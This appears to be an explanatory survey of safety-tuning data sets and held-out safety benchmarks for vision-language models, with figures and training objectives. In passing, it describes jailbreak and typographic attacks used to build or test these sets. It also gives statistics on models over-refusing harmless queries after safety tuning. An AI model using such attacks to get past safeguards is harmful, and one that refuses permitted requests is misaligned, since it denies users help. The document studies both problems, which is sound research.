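# Safety-tuning data and held-out safety benchmarks for vision-language models

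## What safety fine-tuning of a vision-language model is, and why it needs a separate test

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some VLMs also answer in coordinates that mark a point or a box in the image. People use these models to read scanned documents, describe photographs and, inside software agents, find the button to click. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a VLM decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers train the model on a collection of images, queries and suitable responses (the safety-tuning set), then test it on a second collection (the evaluation set), which is often a published safety benchmark. How much a better score indicates about the model's safety depends largely on how similar the two sets are.

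### How the parts fit together

Many VLMs start from an existing language model. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, list three usual components: a vision encoder, a projection layer and a large language model. The vision encoder converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers). The projection layer maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents tokens, the word fragments it works with. The language model then processes the mapped vectors, called image tokens, and the text tokens as one sequence and produces its answer token by token. In Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, the encoder takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, and the language model receives 256 image tokens for each (Gulati and Raval, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, 2026).

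An early stage of training aligns the encoder's output with the language model. A later stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the combined system on tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. This later stage usually changes the language model's weights, since VLMs built around a frozen language model have tended to do worse on images. However, the language model has normally already been safety-trained, and almost none of the new tasks require it to refuse.

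### Items and measures

A training item consists of an image, a query and a target response. An evaluation item needs only the image and the query, because the model under test supplies the response. The harm may be in the query, in the image, or only in the combination of the two. A refusal is a response that declines the request.

The most common measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful queries that the model answers harmfully, by the study's own scoring rule. Even a plainly worded harmful question counts as an attack. Scoring rules differ between studies. Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, instead use Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels responses as safe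 or unsafe.

The two rules score responses that neither refuse nor do harm differently. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,800 responses by hand and needed a separate "neutral" class for such responses, because a model may miss the harmful intent of a question and give advice that runs counter to it. Phrase matching counts such a response as a successful attack, while a good classifier does not. ASR figures from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable, and the ASR does not always equal 100% minus the refusal rate.

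A model over-refuses when it refuses a harmless query, and its over-refusal rate is the share of harmless queries it refuses. XSTest, a text benchmark, contains 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, so it can measure both attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal rate.

### How visual instruction tuning weakens refusal

Zong and colleagues gave the same harmful XSTest questions, without images, to a language model and to the VLM built from it. The language model, Vicuna-v1.5-7B, answered 19 of the 200 questions (9.5%). The VLM, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which contains Vicuna after visual instruction tuning, answered 53 (26.5%).

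One possible cause was the training data, much of which other language models had written. Llama Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's training samples as unsafe. Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, but the share of harmful questions it answered fell only to 22.5%, or 45 questions. The cleaning helped the 13B version more. Its rate had risen from 5.5% to 10.0% and fell back to 6.5%. Variants trained with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, were more affected by the flagged samples. The 7B LoRA model answered 31.0% of the harmful questions before the cleaning and 21.5% after it.

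The classifier surely missed some harmful samples, and those might account for the rest of the safety loss. Lee and colleagues tried to rule this out by filtering the data with a text classifier and an image classifier before turning LLaMA-2 Chat 7B into a VLM. The model's average ASR on two text benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and in a repeat with Vicuna it rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. But their filter could have missed samples too. Text-only models provide better evidence. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety in Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is unlikely to contain harmful content.

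Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting, in which a model that trains for a long time on other tasks gets worse at responding properly to harmful requests. All three VLMs in their study produced harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. The forgetting seems selective, though. Lee and colleagues measured the same average accuracy, 51.4%, before and after the conversion on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. They also found that freezing layers 6 to 14 of the language model, which earlier work had linked to refusal, cut the text ASR from 58.6% to 41.3% in that comparison, while freezing the layers below or above them did not help.

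On XSTest, LLaVA-v1.5-7B also answered more of the harmless questions than Vicuna did, 91.2% against 74.0%. The gap between the percentages of harmless and harmful questions answered was therefore almost the same for both models, at 64.5 points for Vicuna and 64.7 for LLaVA. This suggests that, at least on this test, the VLM became more willing to answer both kinds of question but could tell them apart about as well as before. Results on the harmful questions alone would not have shown this.

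### Newer models

The LLaVA and LLaMA-2 measurements were made on models that have since been superseded, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to current ones. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes that most modern VLMs already include some safety tuning. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL goes through supervised training and then reinforcement learning that includes a stage for human preferences, according to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

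In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 472 openly harmful requests to ten VLMs, some adapted from a language model and some released as multimodal from the start. Without an image, the models refused between 79.2% and 99.6% of the requests. When a harmful image was added, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate went from 97.0% to 98.1%, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. Some of the refusals behind the high figures may reflect familiarity, because the requests come from two public benchmarks that developers have had for more than two years.

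Further training can also weaken this safety. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on pictures of faces with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it unrelated questions about everyday images. A judge model, which is used to label responses, scored the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average rose from 1.37 to 39.12 when a tenth of the training data was harmful, and to 70.71 when all of it was. The paper also prints 39.12 for a quite different run, so the exact value may be a mistake. With the fully harmful training set, unrelated questions without images gave only 41.19, so a text-only check would have considerably understated the damage. The training data was harmful by design, so the experiment shows how fragile a newer VLM's safety is, but not that training on harmless image tasks would have the same effect.

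Safety tuning therefore no longer starts from an unsafe model. The backbone, which here means the whole model before the safety fine-tuning under study, may already refuse most of the test prompts, so its scores are needed to determine what the tuning added.

### Two ways of tuning for safety

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given target responses: refusals or warnings for harmful queries, ordinary answers for harmless ones. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the usual objective as a sum to be minimised:

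ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D_u for the harmful items with their safe responses, and D_r for a "retain" set of harmless or general items. Each ℓ measures how far the model's responses are from the targets in the corresponding set. The coefficient γ ≥ 0 sets how much the loss on D_r counts. If γ is zero, nothing in the objective penalises a model that refuses everything.

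Preference optimisation trains a model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, given the same image and query. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Lee and colleagues applied DPO with image-and-text preference data to a VLM built on the language model Tulu-2. The attack success rate on image benchmarks fell from 95.4% to 14.0%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 14.4% to 42.0%.

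Both methods need safety data that include images. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on a text-only safety set, which reduced its ASR to zero on AdvBench, a text benchmark of harmful instructions, but only from 87.46% to 85.13% on harmful queries about harmless pictures. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, their own image-and-text set, reduced the ASR on those queries to 0.90%.

### What a near-zero score can hide

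That 0.90% was measured on VLGuard's own test split. The test pictures come from the same collections as the training pictures, and the same model wrote the queries for both under the same instructions. A test like this, whose items come from the same sources and process as the training items, is called an in-distribution test.

Suppose a developer gathers 500 harmful items and 500 harmless ones. The harmful items all use memes with large lettering across the picture, because the developer had a collection of memes at hand, and the harmless items all use plain holiday photographs. The developer sets aside 100 items of each kind for testing and trains two models on the rest. Model A learns to refuse harmful requests, while Model B learns to refuse any request whose picture has lettering across it.

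The two models behave identically on the 200 test items. The developer then writes a new test in which the harmful requests are about plain photographs and the harmless ones are about pictures containing text, such as a menu to translate.

| Test | Measure | Model A: refuses harm | Model B: refuses lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items set aside from the same collection | ASR | 0% | 0% |
| | Over-refusal | 0% | 0% |
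| New items with the picture types exchanged | ASR | 0% | 100% |
| | Over-refusal | 0% | 100% |

The developer did not train on the items in the first test, so a perfect score there shows that the model did not merely memorise individual training items. But a model could get that score either by learning to judge harm or by learning a pattern that happened to accompany harm in this collection. Testing on more items from the same collection would not distinguish the two, since Model B would get all of them right.

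Real models behave similarly, though less neatly. Chen and colleagues found that a VLM fine-tuned on VLGuard had learned to associate refusal with a feature of the wording unrelated to harm, even though its ASR on VLGuard's harmful queries was near zero. However, tuning on VLGuard also reduced LLaVA-v1.5-7B's ASR from 90.40% to zero on FigStep, a benchmark built by other researchers, so the tuning did carry over to some material from outside VLGuard.

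How much of the safety training carries over depends on how the test differs from the training data. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked the same harmful questions about the same images twice, once requesting a text answer and once requesting a point or box in the picture. For points and boxes, they counted an explicit decline, an empty result or a mark on plainly irrelevant objects as a refusal. On their test of direct harm, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of the questions when asked for text and 9.7% when asked for a box. They then fine-tuned the model with safety examples that used only text answers. Refusals rose to 86.5% for text but fell to 1.8% for boxes. (The training mixture kept some ordinary localisation tasks, which may have contributed to the fall.) A developer who tested only text answers would have reported an improvement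 of 8.5 points and missed the fall in box refusals.

In 2024, Pantazopoulos and colleagues asked for test prompts that are held out or regularly updated. "Held-out" means kept out of training, but the term is vague unless the writer specifies whether single items, a category of harm, a whole dataset or a whole domain was kept out.

### Robustness

Robustness means that a model still behaves safely when the wording, the image source or the form of the risk changes, and that it does not achieve this by refusing harmless queries. Many papers use the word more narrowly, for resistance to deliberate attacks. The wider sense fits the purpose of safety fine-tuning better, because most users never attack a model but still send it requests unlike anything in the tuning set.

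Two models from Lee and colleagues show why both halves of the definition matter. Both are versions of LLaMA-2 Chat fine-tuned on VLGuard. When the safety data was mixed into the visual instruction tuning, the ASR on image benchmarks was 3.1% and the model refused a moderate 21.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, but it still answered 44.8% of harmful text queries harmfully. When the safety data was added as a separate stage afterwards, the ASR was 0.7% on both image and text benchmarks, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. The original LLaMA-2 Chat had refused 68.0% of them, so on text the second model was again about as overcautious as the original.

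## Building the safety-tuning set

The developer of a safety-tuning set decides which harms to cover, where to get the images, who or what writes the queries, what the target responses look like, how much harmless data to add and how to train on the result. VLGuard is a good set to start with because it is small, its makers describe each step, and some later sets reuse its images.

### VLGuard step by step

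Zong and colleagues began with OpenAI's usage policies and Meta's guide to responsible use. From these they drew four categories of harm (privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech) and split them into nine subcategories. They took the images from five existing datasets, which cover privacy-sensitive photographs, hateful memes, harmful political memes, harmful objects and bad advertisements. They then ran every picture through GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, with the same prompt:

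1. GPT-4V judges whether the picture itself is harmful.
2. For a harmful picture, it names the category, writes one instruction about the picture and explains in the response why the picture is harmful.
3. For a harmless picture, it writes one safe and one harmful instruction, with a response to each.

The training split contains 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images. Each harmful image has one instruction-response pair and each safe image has two, for a total of 3,023 pairs. In about a third of them (1,023), the target response is an ordinary helpful answer.

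Each safe image appears twice, once with a request the model should answer and once with a request it should decline, so the model can't sort these items by the picture alone. Harmful images always come with a warning or refusal, never with a harmless question and a helpful answer. A content moderator who asks the tuned model what a hateful meme says may get a refusal, and VLGuard's own test would not count this as a mistake, because the test items follow the same pattern. VLGuard also lacks pairs in which the same query is safe with one picture and unsafe with another. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases a whole dataset on such pairs.

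### Five later sets

The best-known successors to VLGuard differ from it mainly in what they train the model to do. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) provides two responses to each query and marks the better one. BeaverTails-V, introduced in *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also has two responses per query but ranks them separately for helpfulness and safety. The Multi-Image Safety (MIS) set, from *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025), has two images per item and target responses that reason about the danger. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TiS, a set for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. HoliSafe covers every combination of safe and unsafe images with safe and unsafe text, including a safe image and safe text that are unsafe together.

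| Set | Training items | Images | Writer of the queries | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | about 3,000 | five existing datasets | GPT-4V | refusal or explanation; helpful answer |
| SPA-VL | 93,258 of 100,788 | search in LAION-5B, a web image collection | two Gemini models | chosen and rejected response |
| BeaverTails-V | about 30,000 | Yandex image search | Ovis1.6-Gemma2-9B | two responses, ranked twice |
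| MIS | about 4,000 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | reasoning, then a safe response |
| TiS | a selection from VLGuard and SPA-VL | as in the two sources | as in the two sources | long reasoning, then a safe response |
| HoliSafe | 10,215 | existing datasets and generated images | GPT-4o | refusal or helpful answer, plus a safety label for the image |

The BeaverTails-V figure comes from *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which also lists about 590 test items. HoliSafe's documentation elsewhere lists 10,951 training items.

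### Harm categories

SPA-VL divides harm into 53 classes at its finest level, compared with 20 in BeaverTails-V and 18 in HoliSafe. Despite the number of classes, its coverage is uneven, with 14,179 training items on fraud and deceptive action but only 1,907 on privacy, about 2% of the set. For *MSR-Align*, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) discarded items from overrepresented categories until the 20 categories were balanced.

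The developer also has to define where each category ends, since that determines which harmless items lie just outside it. HoliSafe's guidelines classify a realistic photograph of a firearm as unsafe and a toy gun as safe. They exempt clear drug-prevention campaigns from the rule against drug content. They are less consistent on self-harm, where they classify any image with the word "suicide" printed in it as unsafe but prevention material as safe. A crisis-line poster that includes the word falls under both rules. If annotators follow the first rule, the training data will teach the model to refuse when the word appears in an image, even if the image is meant to prevent suicide.

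### Image sources

Existing labelled datasets are convenient, but they limit a developer to harms that someone has already collected. Searching the web by category gives more variety. Zhang and colleagues used six search terms for each of their 53 classes and ended up with 31,894 training images. However, a search for a harm can easily return a related but harmless picture. Ji and colleagues had experts label SPA-VL's images and found that more than half of those in categories such as unfair behaviour and risky financial practices were safe. They regard this as a flaw and filtered their own search results by hand over several rounds. But harmless pictures are useful when paired with harmful queries, as in VLGuard, because the model then has to read the query. They become a problem if hardly any item requires the model to recognise a danger in the picture.

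Image generators can supply pictures that are rare, or that would expose real people if they were photographs. HoliSafe used generated pictures for that reason, and all the pictures in the MIS training set are generated. Stable Diffusion made a first picture for MIS from the name of an object, a VLM rewrote the description to fit the query better, and Stable Diffusion made a second picture from the new description. Generated pictures can have a recognisable look. If most of the harmful items have it and most of the harmless ones don't, the model can learn to refuse pictures with that look, much as Model B in the previous section learned to refuse pictures with lettering.

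Reusing images can also mean that a developer who trains on one dataset and tests on another is testing the model on pictures it was trained on. HoliSafe contains pictures from SPA-VL and VLGuard, and MSR-Align takes many of its items from BeaverTails-V.

### Who writes the queries

Models wrote the queries in all six sets. Most models that write well have been trained to avoid harmful text, so Zhang and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a way of getting around that training. They first had Gemini write an easy question about each picture, typically beginning with "what" or "how". A second Gemini model turned it into a harder question and a harder statement. A safety classifier rated nearly half of the resulting queries as unsafe. The rest give the model being tuned some practice with queries that touch on a sensitive subject without asking for anything harmful.

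A single writer working from a single prompt tends to repeat the same patterns. If it opens harmful queries differently from harmless ones, the model can learn to tell them apart by their openings, which is how the VLGuard shortcut mentioned earlier arose. The writer may also name the danger in the query, so the image adds little. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found that the label can often be predicted from the request text alone, even in HoliSafe, which was designed around combinations of image and text.

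Ding and colleagues tried to keep harmful intent out of the text of their queries. Their pipeline writes a harmful query about two objects, replaces the objects' names with references to the images, and then removes harmful wording from the remaining text. Human experts and GPT-4o sorted the results. Items whose text still showed dangerous intent went into the training set, and the neutral ones became the test set. The MIS training queries are therefore more openly harmful than the test queries.

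### Short refusals or reasoned ones

VLGuard's responses to harmful items are mostly brief and begin with an apology. Short refusals are easy to produce and check, contain no harmful detail, and reduce the ASR very effectively. To study their other effects, Ding and colleagues kept VLGuard's harmful items but had a larger VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, write new responses that briefly analyse why the request is unsafe before declining or giving safe advice. They then tuned the same models on each set of responses.

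One test was MSSBench, in which the same query is harmless with one picture and dangerous with another. The model should help in the first case and warn or decline in the second. Another test was a general benchmark with several images per question. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Target responses | MSSBench, safe | MSSBench, unsafe | General, several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
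| Qwen2-VL-7B | no tuning | 99.2 | 5.0 | 62.9 |
| | short | 64.4 | 62.1 | 45.8 |
| | reasoned | 91.2 | 23.0 | 61.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | no tuning | 99.7 | 3.0 | 60.7 |
| | short | 63.3 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| | reasoned | 88.3 | 35.4 | 59.7 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the models tuned on short refusals refuse most pictures rather than recognising the danger. As evidence, they report that the tuned Qwen2-VL refused 42.2% of the safe instructions with a blank white image and 17.6% with no image.

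The MSSBench columns fit that explanation only in part. If a model refused at random, its two percentages would add up to about 100, because refusing more often raises one and lowers the other. With short refusals, the sum is 126 for Qwen2-VL and 124 for InternVL, so both had learned something about which situations are dangerous. With reasoned responses, the sums are 114 and 124. On this test, the reasoned responses made the models much more willing to answer but no better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones. Their clearer advantage is in general ability, where Qwen2-VL lost 17 points with short refusals and about one with reasoned responses.

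Training on answers alone can make a reasoning model stop reasoning before it answers, which is another reason to include reasoning in the training targets. To write the reasoning for TiS, Lou and colleagues first had a VLM describe each picture. They then gave the description and written safety guidelines to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons well but accepts only text. A second language model and human annotators then corrected or removed faulty items, such as responses that mentioned "the caption" as if the user had supplied one.

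Lou and colleagues also trained on TiS with the reasoning removed, which shows how much of the gain comes from the reasoning. On FigStep, where the harmful request is printed in the picture, the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT had an attack success rate of 62.6% after tuning on VLGuard, 28.6% after tuning on the TiS answers alone and 12.2% after tuning on the full TiS items. Selecting and rewriting the answers therefore accounted for about two thirds of the difference between VLGuard and TiS. On MM-SafetyBench, another harmful-query benchmark, the answers alone did slightly better than the full items (6.7% against 8.9%), apparently because the longer reasoning sometimes led the model to treat a harmful request as neutral.

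Safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Tuning another model, R1-Onevision, on TiS cut the share of its FigStep responses that contained unsafe reasoning from 57.0% to 2.8%. But 15.8% of the answers were still unsafe, and nearly all of these followed reasoning rated safe. A developer who uses targets that include reasoning needs to check the reasoning and the answer separately.

Tying the reasoning to written rules can make it easier to check. In MSR-Align, each of the 20 categories has a policy with numbered rules, and the target response describes the relevant part of the picture, cites a rule and then decides. Xia and colleagues kept only items that GPT-4o gave full marks for safety, use of the policy, fit with the picture and fluency.

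### Preference pairs

A preference pair can record that one response is better than another even if neither is ideal. For SPA-VL, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from 12 models, sorted them into safety groups with a classifier and drew two for each query from different groups. GPT-4V then chose the better one, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, because judge models can favour whichever response comes first.

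Chosen responses are not necessarily safe. The classifier rated 11.7% of those in the training set as unsafe, including 17.9% of those in the persuasion and manipulation category. It rated only 42.2% of the rejected responses as unsafe, so in many pairs the model learns which of two acceptable answers is preferable. The chosen responses are also about a fifth longer on average, so the model may learn to prefer longer answers.

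These figures matter when other researchers use SPA-VL as a baseline. Lou and colleagues used it for supervised fine-tuning of their models. If the chosen responses serve as the targets, the model also learns to imitate the unsafe ones. A weak result from such a run is little evidence of how well SPA-VL works as preference data, its intended use.

Combining helpfulness and safety in one choice also hides conflicts between them, such as when a curt refusal is safer but less helpful. BeaverTails-V records the two judgements separately and adds a safety score from −3 to 3. A plain refusal scores 0 or 1, while a response that warns the user and explains the problem scores 2 or 3. The models that supplied the responses seldom produced concise refusals, so Ji and colleagues added some from another model, at a rate of 4%. To get varied pairs, they picked one response at random and paired it with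 the response most different in meaning, measured by the distance between vectors representing the two texts.

### How much harmless data

The harmless third of VLGuard is not enough to prevent over-refusal. Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard alone and found that it answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary items from LLaVA's original training data raised the share to 80.8%. Adding 5,000 text-only items from Alpaca, a general instruction set, instead raised it to 81.1%, so the source of the harmless data hardly mattered here. Both additions made the model modestly less safe. The share of harmful XSTest questions that it answered rose from zero to 6.0% with the LLaVA items and to 8.5% with Alpaca, while the ASR on VLGuard's harmful queries about safe pictures stayed at about 1%.

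The model tuned on VLGuard alone refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions, yet it averaged 61.57 on general image tasks, slightly above the original model's 61.42. Those tasks contain few questions that look harmful, so they would not have revealed how overcautious the model was.

The developers of HoliSafe varied the harmless share in smaller steps, again with a LLaVA 7B model:

| Harmless items added | Average ASR | Harmless queries refused |
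|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 19.2% | 0.1% |

They settled on 10,000, roughly one for each HoliSafe item. The added data raised ASR by five points and lowered refusals by only 0.7 points on HoliSafe's own harmless queries, which resemble harmless items in the training set. The VLGuard experiment indicates that refusals could fall much more on queries from elsewhere, which would better justify the increase in ASR.

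Ding and colleagues needed far less general data, adding only 500 items to the 4,000 in MIS (11% of the total). The tuned InternVL2.5-8B gained an average of 0.83 points across five general benchmarks. They put the corresponding share for VLGuard at 33%, which matches the share of VLGuard's own harmless items without the extra 5,000. If they left out those 5,000, some of the over-refusal they found with short refusals may come from the missing harmless data.

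### How much safety data

Zong and colleagues also tuned the model on 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 safety samples while keeping the amount of harmless data fixed. Small amounts of safety data were already effective against plainly worded harmful requests. Larger amounts mainly helped against a simple attack that tells the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, and the model kept answering the harmless XSTest questions. The added samples all came from VLGuard, so the experiment shows how quickly more of the same data stops helping against plain requests, but not how much a wider range of harms or image sources would add. With SPA-VL, Zhang and colleagues did find further gains from more data, as well as from more varied responses and question types.

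Careful selection can partly make up for a smaller dataset. For *SaFeR-VLM*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected about 10,000 items from about 159,000 in SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and a third dataset. They had seven VLMs answer each item repeatedly and a judge model score the answers. They kept items with middling average scores and large differences between attempts, which excluded most items the models always got right or always got wrong.

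Datasets for training guard models, the classifiers that detect harmful content, have become much larger. In August 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*SafeAtlas-VL*, 2026) released 1,503,284 training instances on 746,895 images. They filtered these images from a pool that included more than 200 million photographs, removed near-duplicates and had VLMs write up to four requests per image and four responses per request. In each instance, the classifier has to rate an image, a request or a response on a five-level scale from safe to unsafe. The set is for training guard models, not assistants that have to answer requests.

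SafeAtlas-VL also shows how uncertain automatic labels are in a dataset this large. Three existing guard models labelled the requests and responses, and they disagreed so often that Wang and colleagues used the disagreement to define the three middle levels of the rating scale. One of the three models accepts only text, so it could not take the image into account. Human reviewers checked 4,500 instances and accepted 94.3%. If the same error rate held across the dataset, about 86,000 instances would be wrong.

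### The training objective

The supervised objective from the previous section, ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r), uses the same kind of loss for the unsafe data D_u and the retained harmless data D_r:

ℓ(θ; D) = −(1/|D|) Σ_(x,q,y)∈D Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, q, y_<t)

x is the image, q is the query and y is the target response. y_t is the t-th token of the response, and y_<t are the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to y_t, and |D| is the number of items in D. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to every token of the target.

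In practice, a developer often mixes the two kinds of data and averages the loss over all items. With n_u unsafe and n_r harmless items, minimising this average is the same as minimising the objective with γ = n_r / n_u, so the item counts determine γ even if the developer never chooses it. For VLGuard alone, γ is 1,023 / 2,000, or about 0.5. The 5,000 extra items raise it to about 3.0. For MIS, it is 500 / 4,000, or 0.125. Because the loss adds up over the tokens of each response, long answers also count for more than short ones, so a set of brief refusals has less weight than its number of items suggests.

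For preference pairs, DPO minimises

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w | x, q) / π_ref(y_w | x, q)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x, q) / π_ref(y_l | x, q)) ) ]

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and E the average over all pairs. π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β > 0 controls how strongly the loss reacts to a departure from the starting model.

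At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the value inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can also fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The lost probability may move to responses that appear in neither column of the data. The comparison with π_ref limits how far the model drifts, but it doesn't prevent over-refusal, as Lee and colleagues' DPO experiment showed.

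Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes during training. Ji and colleagues use the two rankings in BeaverTails-V to maximise helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. A multiplier adjusts the weight of harm during training, and they had to bound it with a budget because the process was unstable. Yi and colleagues sample a group of responses to each query and compute (R − μ) / s for each response, where R is its reward and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with rewards above the mean become more likely. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that query, which is a good reason to select items on which models are inconsistent. When a response is unsafe, the model must explain what was wrong and write a corrected version, which is then scored.

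### Tuning afterwards or mixing the data in

A developer can apply the safety data to a finished VLM (post-hoc fine-tuning) or add it to the data for visual instruction tuning (mixed fine-tuning). Post-hoc tuning is quick. Zong and colleagues tuned the 7B LLaVA model on VLGuard and 5,000 harmless items in less than an hour, using two A100 graphics processors. It is also the only option for many recent models, whose original training data is not public. Mixed tuning requires the whole instruction-tuning run, but the safety data adds almost no computation, since VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data for LLaVA and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2.

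Zong and colleagues found little difference between post-hoc and mixed tuning. The 7B LLaVA model answered 80.8% of the harmless XSTest questions after post-hoc tuning and 82.4% after mixed tuning. It answered 6.0% of the harmful questions after post-hoc tuning and 4.0% after mixed tuning. But in Lee and colleagues' comparison, the model with a separate safety stage refused far more harmless questions than the mixed one. Post-hoc tuning seems to depend more on including the right proportion of harmless examples, because safety data makes up a large part of the training data in that stage, whereas mixed tuning uses several hundred ordinary items for each safety item.

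## Building and scoring the evaluation set

A tuning set can tolerate some mistakes because the model learns from thousands of items. In an evaluation set, every wrong label makes the score less accurate, and the score doesn't measure any type of harm that the items leave out. The size of an evaluation set therefore matters less than known coverage, verified labels, harmless control items and a scoring rule that the tester fixes before seeing any results.

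### What a test set needs

Planning for coverage starts with who will use the model and for what. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user is an adult chatting with a general-purpose assistant, and that they may be vulnerable or malicious but have no technical skill in attacking models. It lists 40 hazards and has five test cases for each, so every hazard has the same weight. VLGuard's test set is less even, with 111 harmful pictures in the sexually explicit subcategory but only 18 in disinformation, where a single response moves the attack success rate by 5.6 percentage points. Even the larger *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has only 28 items on human trafficking out of 2,241.

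Labels need to be checked independently of the model that wrote the items. The MSTS researchers wrote their prompts by hand and reviewed each other's work in several rounds. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the questions, then discarded those that GPT-4 answered precisely. This removes many harmless questions, but also any harmful ones that GPT-4 answered when it should have refused, so the benchmark partly reflects what GPT-4 refused in 2023.

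Safety benchmarks most often lack harmless control queries. MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, SIUO and MSTS have none, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on all four. VLGuard's test set has 558 harmless queries, but Zong and colleagues use them to compare the quality of the model's answers with GPT-4V's, not to count refusals. VLSU and MOSSBench pair harmless queries with sensitive pictures to count refusals.

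### What the common benchmarks test

VLGuard's test set has the same structure as its training set and contains 558 safe and 442 unsafe pictures. Its three subsets are harmless queries about safe pictures (Safe-Safe), harmful queries about safe pictures (Safe-Unsafe) and queries about unsafe pictures (Unsafe). Safe-Unsafe tests whether the model recognises a harmful request, and Unsafe tests whether it recognises a harmful picture. After tuning, one model's ASR was 0.90% on Safe-Unsafe, or five responses out of 558, and 0.23% on Unsafe, or one out of 442.

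MM-SafetyBench moves part of a harmful request from the text into the picture. It has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with a generated illustration, a picture of printed words and a combination of the two, which makes 5,040 items. FigStep uses only pictures of printed text, with 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. *FigStep* (2023) proposes it as a baseline for checking whether a model's safety training carries over from text to pictures.

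An average over MM-SafetyBench mixes two different kinds of scenario. Eight of the 13 concern harmful subjects such as fraud and malware. The other five are political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. A response counts as safe in the political scenarios only if the model expresses no opinion, and in the advice scenarios only if it includes a disclaimer and a risk warning. Without any picture, LLaVA-v1.5-7B had an average ASR of 41.0%, with 11.4% on the eight harmful scenarios and 88.4% on the other five. With the combined pictures, the ASR rose to 55.6% on the eight harmful scenarios and to 98.6% on the other five, which had little room to rise. Teaching a model to add disclaimers could therefore lower the overall average considerably without making the model any safer about fraud or malware.

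JailBreakV-28K, introduced in *JailBreakV* (2024), tests resistance to jailbreaks and has about 28,000 items. Researchers often use much smaller parts of it. All the JailBreakV scores that Wu and colleagues report are multiples of 1/280, which suggests they tested on 280 items. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the harmful items in one smaller version were recognisable as harmful from the text alone, so the benchmark doesn't necessarily test whether a model understands the picture.

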